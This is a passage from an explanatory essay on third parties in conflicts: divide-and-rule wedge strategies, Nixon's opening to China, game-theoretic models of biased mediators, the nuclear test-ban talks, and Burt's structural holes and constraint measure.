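The supplier earned the most when it could talk privately with each buyer. Open talk raised the group's total earnings, but the supplier earned 8.6 points less than with private talk. Möllers and colleagues explain this with a simple bargaining model. If the supplier bargains separately with each buyer over 50 points and each pair splits them evenly, the supplier gets 25 points from each deal, or 50 in total. If all three bargain together over 100 points and split them evenly, it gets only 33. The actual drop was smaller than this model predicts. Another standard formula, based on what each party adds to the group, predicted that the supplier would instead earn more in the open talks.

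The experimenters decided who could talk to whom, so this was not quite divide and rule. The supplier could also read every channel the buyers had, so the experiment does not show what the buyers could have achieved by plotting together in secret. When everyone could use both private and open channels, the results were closer to those of open talk. A supplier that wants to keep its conversations separate may therefore have to prevent open talk. Under open talk, the group restricted supply, so the buyers' gain came partly at the expense of consumers, whose calculated benefit fell to 17.1 points, from 34.1 under private talk.

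### Wedges between states

A state usually has no authority to forbid two others to ally, so it has to use inducements or threats. In *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, the political scientist Timothy Crawford (2011) calls these efforts "wedge strategies" and defines them as attempts to keep a hostile alliance from forming or to break up an existing one. It may be enough for one target to stay neutral when the other fights, even if the two do not become enemies.

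Crawford argues that the wedges likely to have large effects rely on selective accommodation, making concessions to one potential opponent in order to isolate another. C's payment to A works in the same way. Britain tried this defensively with Italy in the late 1930s, but Italy allied with Germany anyway. Germany used it offensively in August 1939, when it secured Soviet neutrality by promising territory in eastern Europe and then invaded Poland. Less than two years later, Germany invaded the Soviet Union as well.

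Threats are more controversial. Crawford holds that rewards work better because coercion drives enemies closer together, but Izumikawa says that enough historical cases contradict this. He argues that dividers usually prefer rewards but turn to coercion when they see a grave threat. *Accommodation or Coercion*, a dissertation on the same choice, points to two factors: the divider's leverage over the target and how closely the target already cooperates with the adversary on security.

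These explanations are compatible, since a state may coerce both because it is frightened and because it has little to offer. They explain why a state chooses coercion but not whether coercion works. Crawford (2021), in *The Power to Divide*, adds that a divider's own alliances can hinder its efforts. One reason may be that the concession the target wants most would often hurt an ally.

### Nixon's opening to China

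The American opening to China in the early 1970s is probably the best-known wedge of the Cold War, but the United States did not cause the split it exploited. The Soviet Union withdrew its advisers from China in 1960, and in March 1969, two months after Richard Nixon became president, Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the Ussuri River. Dulles had argued in 1953 that heavy American pressure on China would strain its alliance with Moscow, but historians usually attribute the break more to ideology, Mao Zedong's ambitions and Soviet alarm at the risks he took than to American pressure.

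In July 1971 Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, secretly visited Beijing, and Nixon then announced that he would go himself. The Soviet government had been slow to agree to a summit, but within a month it invited him to Moscow. Nixon visited China in February 1972 and signed two arms control agreements in Moscow in May. So far the United States looks like a rejoicing third, because China and the Soviet Union were enemies, each wanted to keep it from siding with the other, and Nixon got something from both.

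But Kissinger also gave Chinese officials intelligence about Soviet forces, and he privately advised Nixon to lean toward China against the Soviet Union for years to come. This help made it easier for China to go on resisting Moscow. It was divide and rule if Kissinger meant it to prolong the quarrel, but closer to ordinary support for a weaker state if he only wanted to deter a Soviet attack. He probably wanted both, and classifying the separate acts makes more sense than classifying the whole policy.

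It is also unclear how much difference the American help made. China and the Soviet Union had their own reasons to stay hostile, including Soviet troops on China's border and later the Soviet war in Afghanistan. They restored normal relations in 1989, after Moscow made concessions on these issues. The United States had benefited from their division for nearly two decades but could not make it permanent.

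### Declining to help

A third party may also do nothing about a conflict. For example, a neutral country that could mediate between two hostile neighbors might stay out because it sells weapons to both. It gains from the quarrel and may hope that the quarrel continues. This is not admirable, but the country is still a rejoicing third. The neighbors would be quarreling even if it did not exist, so its refusal to mediate does not preserve the division.

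The refusal counts as divide and rule if it deliberately blocks an agreement that the rivals could otherwise reach. The neutral country might be their only channel of communication and stop passing on messages, or it might become the mediator to keep out a better one. Likewise, the employers' refusal to deal with outside negotiators prevented the workers from bargaining together.

A third party is dividing the rivals if it intentionally makes them less likely to agree than they would be without it. But it may be hard for an outsider to tell whether a mediator failed on purpose.

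### Strong and weak dividers

Most of Simmel's dividers are rulers, employers or conquerors. They can ban associations, award ranks and confiscate estates because they already have power over the other two parties. A weak third party has no such authority, and a bribe it can afford may not interest a great power. For the same reason, the United States and China can divide third countries over AI more easily than one of those countries can divide the United States and China.

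A weak party can still provoke a fight between the other two. Simmel mentions three job applicants, one of whom gets the other two to ruin each other's chances with gossip. On a larger scale, the kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia helped bring about a war between France and Austria. Its prime minister, Camillo Cavour, wanted Austria out of northern Italy but could not defeat it alone. In 1858 he secretly agreed with Napoleon III of France on a war that Austria would appear to have started, and the next spring Austria responded to his provocations with an ultimatum. The French did much of the fighting in the war that followed, and Piedmont gained Lombardy.

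Cavour had not divided two friends, however, because Napoleon already wanted to weaken Austria. Cavour also could not control what followed. A weak state may be able to help start a quarrel between stronger ones, but the stronger states decide when to end it. Napoleon agreed to an armistice in July 1859 without consulting Cavour, which left Venetia in Austrian hands, and France took Savoy and Nice the following year.

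Even strong rulers may lose by dividing their subjects. The political science blog Duck of Minerva describes an early draft of a model by Brenton Kenkel, in which groups split their effort between productive work, resisting a ruler and fighting one another. Groups that fight one another resist less, so the ruler can take a larger share of what they produce. But they also produce less, and in the model this loss outweighs the ruler's gain from the larger share. A ruler may benefit from exploiting existing divisions, but would generally be better off with a united population.

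Kenkel (2023), in *Social Conflict and the Predatory State*, finds that division benefits only rulers whose income, such as revenue from natural resources, does not depend on their subjects' work. A third country that depends on trade with both rivals is more like a ruler who depends on taxes. It may gain from some tension between them, but it will suffer if they ruin each other.

A divider also risks being found out. Simmel thought the third party should keep its distance from the fight it starts, and that its victims' most sensible response would be to unite against it. In July 1954 agents of Israeli military intelligence planted firebombs in Egypt, including at American libraries in Cairo and Alexandria. They hoped Egyptian groups would be blamed and Britain would keep its troops at the Suez Canal. Egypt caught the agents, and that October Britain signed an agreement to withdraw. Egypt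 executed two of the agents in January 1955, and the Israeli defense minister resigned soon afterward.

Suppose a third party would gain 10 from a provocation if it stayed secret and lose 40 if it were exposed. The provocation would be worth trying only if the chance of exposure were below one in five. A weak party would probably lose more from exposure, because either of two stronger powers could punish it without the other's help.

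An open offer carries less of this risk. Nixon went to Beijing in front of television cameras, and the Soviet leaders could see that he was improving his position at their expense. They still received him in Moscow three months later, because they wanted agreements of their own.

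## The mediator and the arbitrator

English workers and employers in Simmel's day could take a dispute to a board of conciliation, where they negotiated under a chairman from neither side, who acted as a mediator. They could also agree to go to an arbitrator. Simmel thought the two roles worked differently and depended on different kinds of trust.

### Taking the anger out of a quarrel

Two angry parties tend to make each other angrier. Simmel thought a mediator could stop this by presenting each side's claims to the other without the anger. Feelings usually weaken when a second person passes them on, so each side can hear what the other must insist on. Each side also wants to win the mediator over, so it has to give reasons that an outsider might accept.

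Mediation works best when the parties are angrier than their conflicting interests warrant. Simmel conceded that a mediator can reconcile two parties only if each believes that the facts justify peace. If two states need the same harbor, for example, discussing the dispute calmly will not remove that need.

He also noticed that the loss of feeling has a drawback. A recommendation that passes through several people often fails, even though its content arrives unchanged, because it has lost the warmth that would have persuaded the last person. Threats may weaken in the same way. A government that really will fight may sound as though it is only bargaining when a polite mediator relays its threat.

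Going to an arbitrator takes more trust. Simmel pointed out that arbitration happens only if both sides expect a fair ruling. In an ordinary lawsuit only the plaintiff needs to expect one, since the defendant has to appear anyway. States have sometimes accepted arbitration. In 1872 five arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for damage done by Confederate warships built in British yards, and Britain paid. But governments have seldom let outsiders decide what weapons they may have.

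### Outside the quarrel or on both sides of it

Simmel thought a mediator could be impartial for either of two reasons. The first is that the mediator has no stake in the dispute, as with the chairman who was neither a worker nor an employer. Such a mediator must still care about the people involved, or would have no reason to take the job.

A mediator can also be impartial by sharing both sides' interests equally. Bishops sometimes mediated between the pope and the secular ruler of their diocese, and a district official might do the same between the district and the state. Such mediators understand both sides, but Simmel thought their position was harder than that of a mediator with no stake in the dispute. Nobody can see whether their loyalties are really balanced, and both parties often doubt it.

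The mediator's position is worst for someone deeply attached to both parties, as in many family conflicts. Simmel thought the quarrel could hurt such a person more than taking a side would. The mediation is also more likely to fail, because the stated subject of the quarrel is often a pretext and there is little objective content to bring out. He concluded that people would, other things being equal, prefer a mediator with no stake in the conflict. Medieval Italian cities often hired their judges from elsewhere for this reason.

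Evidence on international organizations suggests the opposite. *Leanings and Dealings* covers all the civil wars in which such organizations mediated between 1975 and 2004. Organizations whose member states supported both sides mediated more successfully than those whose members stayed out, and trade leverage also helped. An organization can include supporters of each side without any single member having divided loyalties, so it may avoid the strain Simmel described.

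Parties may also come to accept a mediator with obvious interests. Stroup (2026) argues in *Constructing the Legitimacy of Mediators* that mediators build legitimacy in particular relationships rather than simply possessing it. Qatar, Türkiye and China are mediating more as Western governments and multilateral bodies become less prominent in peace processes, and none of the three is a disinterested outsider in world politics.

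### Why a peace-loving mediator may not be believed

A mediator who only wants peace has a reason to exaggerate. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, examined a common task of mediators, warning one side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession.

Suppose A holds 60 percent of a disputed territory and B holds 40 percent. If they fight, A would end up with 40 percent on average and suffer losses from the fighting worth another 30 percent. B would average 60 percent, minus its own losses, which only B knows and which could be worth anything from 0 to 40 percent. If they are below 20 percent, B would rather fight than accept its current share. A can lower the risk of a fight by giving up land but does not want to give up more than it must.

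The mediator has some information about B's costs, which is right 60 percent of the time. If A trusts the mediator, its best response to "B probably won't fight" is to keep 50 percent, and its best response to "B probably will fight" is to keep about 42. Kydd's formulas then give these chances of war:

| What the mediator has learned | It says B probably won't fight | It says B probably will fight |
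|---|---|---|
| B probably won't fight | 20% | 3% |
| B probably will fight | 30% | 5% |

War is less likely in the right-hand column whatever the mediator has learned, so a mediator who cares only about peace will always say that B will fight. A can work this out and will ignore the warning even when it is true.

Now suppose the mediator values A's land as much as A does and would also lose 30 from a war. If it learns that B probably won't fight, telling the truth gives it an 80 percent chance of 50 and a 20 percent chance of 10, or 42 on average, while lying gives it about 40.6. If it learns that B probably will fight, telling the truth gives it about 40.1 and lying gives it 38. In both cases this mediator does better by telling the truth, so A can believe its warning.

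With these numbers, the mediator does best by being honest even if its interests don't match A's exactly, as long as it values each point of A's land at between 0.78 and 1.38 times what A does. A mediator less partial to A would exaggerate the danger to prevent a war, and one more partial to A would play it down so that A held out for more.

Kydd presents mediation as a way to make conflict less likely, but in this example honest advice does not change the overall risk. The two reports are equally likely, so the average chance of war is 12.5 percent, the same as if A heard nothing and kept 45 percent. The advice only helps A concede more when B is likely to fight and less when B is not.

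Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin helped persuade Slobodan Milosevic to accept NATO's terms over Kosovo. Russia was friendly to Serbia, so Milosevic could take its warning of a ground invasion seriously.

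Neither case is a clean test. Milosevic had endured more than two months of bombing and may have given in because he was losing Russia's support. Chernomyrdin also came with the Finnish president, Martti Ahtisaari, so Milosevic was not hearing only from a friend.

The source of the mediator's information is also unclear. B would bluff to a trusted mediator just as it would to A, so Kydd assumes the mediator has sources of its own, such as an intelligence service. Salamanca (2023), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, finds this unconvincing, because a third party is unlikely to know more than the disputants unless one of them has told it. Salamanca thinks Haig probably learned of Britain's resolve from Margaret Thatcher's government.

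### Vouching for the other side

Mediators sometimes have to reassure the parties instead of warning them. Two enemies may both be willing to keep an agreement and still refuse to sign, because each fears that the other will cheat. In *The Honest Broker*, Kydd (2005) considered when a mediator can credibly vouch for each side to the other.

Suppose B is deciding whether to disarm under an agreement with A. The mediator gains 1 if both sides comply, gets nothing if there is no agreement, and loses 2 if A cheats. If the mediator thinks A is 80 percent likely to comply, vouching for A is worth 0.8 − (0.2 × 2) = 0.4. If it thinks the chance is only 50 percent, vouching is worth 0.5 − (0.5 × 2) = −0.5, so it will warn B instead. B can trust the mediator's word because the mediator vouches for A only when it thinks A is likely enough to comply.

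A mediator who wanted only an agreement would lose nothing if A cheated, and so would vouch for A regardless, as would a mediator who favored A. A mediator who favored B could be honest with B about A, but A could not trust what the mediator said about B. For both sides to believe the mediator, it must prefer no agreement to seeing either side exploited. Kydd describes such a mediator as in a sense biased toward both, which is close to Simmel's second ground. Simmel considered that position the more awkward one, but here it has an advantage. Kydd's mediator, however, may simply want a moderate outcome and need not be attached to either side.

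The mediator must also not lose too much from conflict, or it would again be tempted to vouch for everyone to secure peace. The published version, *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), keeps this condition and allows that a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias or indifference. In the 2005 draft, a mediator who vouches for a party that then cheats never gets another job.

The two models therefore imply that the best mediator depends on the message. A friend of A is the right person to tell A to give something up, but not to assure B that A will keep its word. Real negotiations usually require both messages.

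### Secrets the mediator keeps

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, showed how a mediator without its own sources of information might get the truth from the parties. The mediator meets each party privately and then makes a proposal that reveals only part of what it has heard.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of that. Each state has a 60 percent chance of being strong and is otherwise weak, and only the state itself knows which. In a war, equally matched states would get 40 each, while a strong state would get 70 against a weak one, which would get 10. If the mediator simply proposes an even split, a strong state will refuse its 50, because it can expect (0.4 × 70) + (0.6 × 40) = 52 from fighting. With these numbers, the mediator's best plan is as follows.

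| What the states privately report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 two-thirds of the time and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 four times in nine and otherwise quits, which leads to war |

A weak state might like to pose as strong, but the risk that the mediator will quit deters it. A strong state accepts an even split because it does not know whether its opponent is weak or strong. The chance that its opponent is weak is one in three, so fighting is worth (⅓ × 70) + (⅔ × 40) = 50 on average, no more than the offer. If it knew that its opponent was weak, it would insist on 70.

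Under this plan, war breaks out 20 percent of the time. If the states had to tell each other their strength directly, the best arrangement that kept them truthful would end in war 30 percent of the time. Even an arbitrator who could enforce decisions would do no better than the mediator. The arbitrator would impose a split of about 63 to 37 on unequal states, the average of the mediator's two proposals.

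All this depends on the mediator's willingness to quit. When both states report that they are strong, they would accept an even split, and a mediator who wants peace will be tempted to propose one every time. If weak states expect that, they will all claim to be strong. Kydd had already argued in 2003 that real mediators could not credibly commit to causing an avoidable war. Hörner and colleagues think some can, but concede that without this commitment mediation may be no more effective than direct talks. In one laboratory test, people were more honest with a mediator than with each other but did not reach peace more often.

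Salamanca uses a similar model in which only one party has a secret and the other decides what to do. In most cases it makes no difference whom the mediator favors. But when the parties' interests conflict sharply and bluffing is unlikely, only a mediator who favors the party making the decision helps, because one who favors the party with the secret protects that party by passing nothing on.

### What the statistics can show

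Hörner and colleagues cite data showing that mediators took part in 30 percent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46 percent of those from 1990 on. Kydd cites Barbara Walter's finding that governments and rebels were 39 percent more likely to bargain successfully with a mediator than without one.

Comparing disputes with and without mediators can be misleading, because mediators do not enter disputes at random. Suppose 60 of 100 easy disputes end in agreement without a mediator. Mediators handle 100 harder disputes, and 40 end in agreement instead of the 20 that would have without mediation. Comparing 40% with 60% would suggest that mediation does harm, even though it doubled the rate of agreement in the harder disputes.

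Disputants seem to save mediation for quarrels they cannot settle alone, as Menninga notes in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* (2024). Cunningham, Bauer and Lansdale find that mediators who try to prevent wars choose disputes they consider more likely to escalate, although geopolitics limits where they can go. Democratic governments, whose voters may punish a failure, apparently prefer easier cases. Researchers therefore cannot correct for selection by assuming that every mediated dispute was hard to settle.

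Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to get involved. The argument depends on biased mediators being relatively ineffective, a claim for which Beber offers qualitative evidence. Third parties with a stake in the outcome have a reason to step in, so the mediators we can observe may include too many partisans and too few of the outsiders who would have done better. In that case, we could learn little about those who have never volunteered from even a perfect comparison of past mediators.

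The parties also influence who mediates. According to *Biased Mediation*, a theoretical paper on how mediators are chosen, disputants will accept a biased mediator if the bias is not too large, and such a mediator can be as effective as an unbiased one. If so, the most partisan candidates never appear in the data either, because disputants reject them.

Studies of mediator bias have had mixed results. Isak Svensson (2007) found that mediators who favored the government in a civil war made an agreement more likely, while those who favored the rebels had no effect. Salamanca's model could explain this if the rebels privately know their own strength and the government decides what to concede. Menninga studied teams of mediators, which handled almost half of the civil war mediation efforts between 1989 and 2005. Teams that included friends of both sides were more likely to get an agreement signed,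 but only when the teams were small.

Gent and Shannon (2011) found in *Bias and the Effectiveness of Third-Party Conflict Management Mechanisms* that, in disputes over rivers, seas and territory, biased third parties were more likely to offer good offices, such as a place to meet, and less likely to arbitrate. Researchers who ignore this difference might attribute the limits of the method to bias. Researchers also define bias in different ways. Kydd called a mediator unbiased if it did not care how the issue was settled, while Robert Rauchhaus called one neutral if it preferred something between the two sides' proposals.

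The statistics fit best with the view that bias helps mediators with some tasks and hinders them with others. They do not support a general rule that mediators should be impartial, or a general rule that they should be biased.

### Britain and the test ban

Britain's part in the nuclear test-ban talks shows what a partial mediator could do over several years. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating in Geneva in October 1958. Britain was an American ally with nuclear weapons, so it was a party to the talks as well as a go-between. It had been reluctant to accept a ban while still developing its hydrogen bomb. But in July 1958 it signed an agreement that gave it access to American nuclear weapons information, and in September it finished its own test series, so it then had much less to lose from a ban.

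The main obstacle was underground tests, which instruments could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites, but the Soviet Union feared espionage and wanted a veto. In Moscow in early 1959, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suggested a fixed number of inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea, and the Americans eventually accepted a quota too. An argument about principle had become one about a number, as Simmel might have hoped. But the two powers never agreed on the number. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections and the Soviet Union was offering three.

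Macmillan also tried to persuade his own ally. In March 1960 the Soviet Union said it would accept an American plan that left out small underground tests, provided all three countries voluntarily stopped those tests for a time. Macmillan flew to the United States to argue for this, and President Dwight Eisenhower, who was already leaning that way, agreed to a temporary pause. In Kydd's theory, a friend can give this kind of advice. On May 1 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit planned for that month collapsed.

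Britain also had some leverage. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States wanted to use Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific, for its own tests. Macmillan agreed but pressed for another approach to Moscow in return. He got it, but the Americans still began testing in April 1962. Zartman (2008), in *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation*, notes that the case for a biased mediator assumes the mediator can deliver the agreement of the side it favors. Britain could plead with the United States but could not deliver its agreement.

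Britain's clearest contribution came in the spring of 1963, when the talks had stalled. Macmillan urged President John F. Kennedy to try again at a higher level. After weeks of redrafting, the two wrote to Khrushchev in April, offering to send senior envoys to Moscow. Khrushchev accepted in June.

Kennedy had reason to discount Macmillan's advice. Macmillan faced a large anti-nuclear movement and an election within eighteen months, so he may have wanted an agreement too much to judge reliably whether one was possible. But Kennedy did not have to trust Macmillan's judgment, because a letter to Khrushchev carried little risk and the reply would show whether Macmillan was right.

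Khrushchev and Kennedy avoided the problem of inspecting underground tests by leaving them out of the ban. On July 2 Khrushchev offered to ban only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. He had rejected a similar Anglo-American draft the previous August. Historians attribute his change of mind mainly to the Cuban missile crisis, the cost of the arms race and his quarrel with China, none of which Britain caused.

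In Moscow, American envoy Averell Harriman and Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko did most of the bargaining. The British envoy, Lord Hailsham, complained to London that Harriman was too rigid. The three initialed the treaty on July 25, after ten days of talks. It suited Britain, which could go on testing underground in Nevada, but it did not include the quota that Macmillan had proposed four years earlier.

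### The eight states and the seismologists

Eight countries outside both alliances tried another approach at the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in March 1962. They were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). In April they proposed that existing national observatories watch for tests and send their data to a commission of scientists. If an event looked suspicious, the country concerned would give the commission information and could invite it to visit. The commission would report what it thought had happened, but it would not be an arbitrator, because each party to the treaty would decide for itself how to respond.

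The Soviet Union accepted the proposal as a basis for talks, and the United States accepted it as one basis among others. Both could accept it because they read it differently. Moscow took it to mean that inspectors could come only by invitation, while Washington insisted that a country must let them in. The vague wording made the proposal easier to accept but did not resolve the main disagreement.

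The eight did help to shift the discussion from the internationally staffed monitoring posts that the two powers' experts had planned in 1958 toward national stations. The Anglo-American proposals of August 1962 for a full ban included both national stations and an international commission. American research also contributed to the shift, having meanwhile shown that distant instruments could detect more than scientists had expected. None of the eight took part in the Moscow talks in 1963.

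Sweden kept working on detection. In 1976, on its initiative, the Geneva disarmament conference created a group of scientific experts to design an international exchange of seismic data. Its members came from both alliances and from neutral countries. Their task was purely technical, and governments would decide whether the system was good enough to verify a ban. This limit probably helped American and Soviet scientists keep meeting when relations between their governments were poor. In 1978 the group outlined a network of about 50 stations, and it ran three large international trials, beginning in 1984.

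Washington and Moscow meanwhile made their own arrangements. In 1974 they had signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1988 they measured explosions at each other's test sites to work out how to verify compliance. Britain joined them for talks on a full ban from 1977 to 1980, but its own stake became an obstacle when the Soviet Union demanded ten monitoring stations on British territory, the same number as for itself and the United States, and Britain would accept only one.

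The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990 and the United States in 1992, for reasons that had little to do with seismology. When negotiations on a full ban began in Geneva in 1994, the experts had a tested design for a seismic network ready. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 50 primary seismic stations, and the network detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

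## Structural holes and the broker's position

In his 1992 book *Structural Holes*, Ronald Burt turned Simmel's rejoicing third into a position in a network. He asked what people and companies gain when their contacts do not deal with each other, whether or not those contacts are rivals.

The gap between two such contacts, called a structural hole, need not be complete. In *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, Burt (2000) explained that people on either side of a hole may know about each other but are busy with their own affairs and pay little attention to the other side. A broker has ties to both sides.

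### Information and control

Brokers benefit partly from what they hear. People who talk to each other a lot tend to know the same things, so a second contact in the same circle adds little new information. Contacts in separate circles each know things the other does not, so the broker hears more, hears it sooner, and is more likely to come to mind when someone in either circle has an opportunity to offer.

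Brokers can also decide what information to pass between the two sides and when. Burt acknowledged that this information may be "accurate, ambiguous, or distorted." Brokers can also present themselves differently to each side. Burt's examples include Cosimo de' Medici, whose rise in fifteenth-century Florence John Padgett and Christopher Ansell had studied. The Medici married into old patrician families and did business with newer ones. These two groups of supporters had few ties to each other, so they could act together only through the Medici. The families who opposed Cosimo had many more ties among themselves, but none of them could give the others orders.

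Being the only link between two sides can make it harder for a broker to win their trust, because they know they cannot check what the broker tells them. The sociologist James Coleman argued that people benefit from networks in which everyone knows everyone else, since members soon find out who is cheating. Two strangers linked only by a broker lack this protection.

Burt's 1992 book describes two strategies for the third party. In the first, the third party stands between people who want the same relationship with it, as a seller does between two buyers. In the second, it stands between people in separate relationships with it who make conflicting demands. A consultant with two clients who both want their work by Friday can tell each about the other's deadline and see which will pay more or wait until Monday.

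In both strategies the third party exploits a tension, which Burt described as "merely uncertainty" and "not the hostility of combatants." The third party has an advantage only while nobody has settled whose wishes will prevail. If one buyer already has a binding contract, the seller has nothing left to negotiate. When neither buyer has a prior claim, the seller can find out what each will pay, even if the buyers are good friends. Hostility without this uncertainty doesn't help the third party. Simmel's small state between two powerful neighbors suffered from their quarrel because each could tell it what to do.

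Burt's wider definition includes many people who help both sides, but a broker may also keep others apart. William Finlay and James Coverdill studied headhunters, who find managers for companies. The headhunters put candidates in touch with the manager who was hiring, but tried to keep that manager away from the company's personnel department, which might have interfered. Finlay and Coverdill thought the headhunters' success depended on both closing one structural hole and opening another.

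### The constraint score

Burt also proposed a way to measure how good a party's position is. His measure, constraint, shows how little room a party's network leaves it to broker, so a low score is better. For a party i, it is

c_i = Σ_j (p_ij + Σ_k p_ik p_kj)²

Here j stands for each of i's contacts in turn, and p_ij is the share of i's dealings that are with j. The second term adds i's indirect dependence on j. It multiplies the share of i's dealings that are with another contact, k, by the share of k's dealings that are with j. Squaring makes one large dependence count for more than several small ones.

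Suppose C has equally strong ties to A and B, who have no tie to each other. Each accounts for half of C's dealings, so C's constraint is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If A and B then form an equally strong tie, each has half its dealings with the other. C's dependence on each of them rises to 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, and its constraint rises to 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125, the maximum for a group of three with equally strong ties.

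Ties between states are rarely equal, and the same formula shows how much this matters.

| C's position | C's constraint |
|---|---|
| Deals equally with A and B, who do not deal with each other | 0.50 |
| Has 90 percent of its dealings with A and 10 percent with B, who do not deal with each other | 0.82 |
| Deals only with A | 1.00 |
| All three deal equally with one another | 1.125 |
| A and B deal with each other nine times as much as either does with C | 1.805 |

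A country that does 90 percent of its trade with one rival is only a little better placed than a country with a single partner, even if the two rivals never trade with each other. The last row describes a small country whose two large partners trade mainly with each other. As their tie grows stronger, C's constraint approaches 2.

### Managers with good ideas

In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt (2004) asked whether brokers at work have better ideas than their colleagues. He surveyed the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company in 2001, and 455 responded. The online survey asked them for one change that would improve the supply chain. It also asked who they had discussed this idea with, who they usually discussed such matters with, and how often those people talked to one another.

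The company had many structural holes for a broker to bridge. The 89 most senior people in the network had 514 connections among them, but only 15 of these directly joined managers in different business units. Most of the rest ran within a unit or through headquarters.

Two senior managers rated the ideas from 1 to 5 without knowing whose they were. One left some ideas unrated, explaining that they were "too local in nature, incomprehensible, vague, or too whiny," and Burt counted these as zero. He measured constraint on a scale with a maximum of 100.

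| Manager's constraint | Average rating of ideas | Share that both judges dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 11–45 | 2.4 | 14% |
| 46–71 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 72–100 | 1.5 | 43% |

One of the best-rated ideas came from a manager with a constraint of 38, who wanted supply-chain staff to help prepare bids for new contracts before the engineers wrote in their usual vendors. A manager with a constraint of 80 suggested that the company carry out the changes the manager's own team had designed, and the judges gave this idea an average score of 0.5.

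Senior managers tended to have better ideas, but this difference disappeared when Burt controlled for constraint. Constraint still predicted the ratings after he controlled for rank, age, education and several other factors. All these factors together explained only about 15 percent of the variation in the ratings, so many brokers had poor ideas and some managers in closed circles had good ones.

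Brokers also did better in their careers. Burt compared salaries after allowing for rank, type of job, age, education, business unit and location. Each extra point of constraint was associated with about $690 less a year for directors and vice presidents, and about $220 less for senior managers. At lower ranks, the link was weak or absent. In the year after the survey, managers with a constraint of 10 had a predicted 68 percent chance of a promotion or an above-average raise, compared with 28 percent for those at 100.

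None of this shows that becoming a broker makes someone more creative or better paid. Able people may attract contacts from other departments. The two judges each ran a large business unit and may have liked ideas about coordinating units because that was their own problem. Burt doubted this but admitted that only an experiment could settle it. He also wrote that the association between brokerage and success "cannot be causal," since a network only gives people an opportunity they may or may not use.

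Other researchers found similar results elsewhere. Burt's earlier review lists studies linking brokerage to higher salaries in a French chemical firm, faster promotion at two American electronics firms, and more completed deals among loan officers at a large bank. Brokers seem to do well in crime too, and Burt's 2004 article mentions studies of organized crime and fraud.

### When everyone looks for holes

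If people gain from brokerage, others will want to do it too. Burt expected the gains to shrink as more people bridged the same hole, with the sharpest drop probably coming from the first few. A broker could keep an advantage if something stopped others from following, and he cited Chinese middlemen in the Thai economy as a case where culture had stopped them. Where information goes out of date quickly, brokers could also stay ahead by continually finding new holes. They may have to, because ties that span holes are fragile. In his study of 345 bankers over four years, nine out of ten of these ties were gone a year later.

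Vincent Buskens and Arnout van de Rijt tested Burt's expectation with a mathematical model in *Dynamics of Networks if Everyone Strives for Structural Holes* (*American Journal of Sociology*, 2008). Everyone in the model adds and drops ties to lower their own constraint, and a new tie needs the consent of both sides. In the networks most likely to last, the members fall into two groups of about equal size, and each member has ties to everyone in the other group and to nobody in their own.

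Suppose six people form two groups of three, and each person is tied only to the three people in the other group. Those three contacts have no ties to one another, so everyone has a constraint of 3 × (⅓)² = 0.33. Dropping a tie would raise a person's constraint to 0.5, and adding one within the group would raise it to 0.54, so nobody wants to change their ties. There are still structural holes between members of the same group, but three people span each hole and nobody is better placed than anyone else.

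A lone broker in a large group would not last long in this model. Suppose one person has ties to four others, who have no other ties. The broker's constraint is 0.25 and everyone else's is 1. If two of the others connect, each one's constraint falls to 0.95, so they have a reason to form the tie, and the broker begins to lose the position.

This argument does not carry over to a group of three. If C is the broker, A and B each have a constraint of 1 while they deal only with C, and 1.125 if they also deal with each other. Judged by constraint alone, A and B should keep C as their broker. This is mostly because the formula counts the ties among a party's contacts but leaves out what A and B pay C for its services, which is probably their main reason to deal directly with each other.

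In *Structural Holes in Social Networks* (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 2007), Sanjeev Goyal and Fernando Vega-Redondo included this payment and found that a central broker can survive. In their model, any two people can produce a gain of 1 by dealing with each other. If they have a direct tie, they get half each. If they can reach each other only through a broker, each of the three gets a third. Ties cost something to maintain, and a broker gets nothing from a pair who have another way to reach each other.

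Suppose again that A and B can deal only through C. A direct tie would raise each one's share by one-sixth, from a third to a half. If the tie would cost each of them more than that, they are better off dealing through C.

Under these rules, the broker in a group of five gets half the gain from each of its own four dealings and a third from each of the six between the others, or 4 in total. The others get 1.5 each, before anyone pays for ties. If two of them connected, they would still need the broker to reach the other two. Goyal and Vega-Redondo found that a network with one central broker tends to form if people can have as many ties as they like. If each person can manage only a few, the likely outcome is a ring in which everyone does equally well.

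These models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about what a tie costs and what it is for. Buskens and van de Rijt assumed that ties are free and that people care only about their constraint. For a third party between two rivals, it seems more useful to ask, as Goyal and Vega-Redondo did, whether dealing directly would cost the rivals more than they lose by going through the broker.

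### What the measure counts

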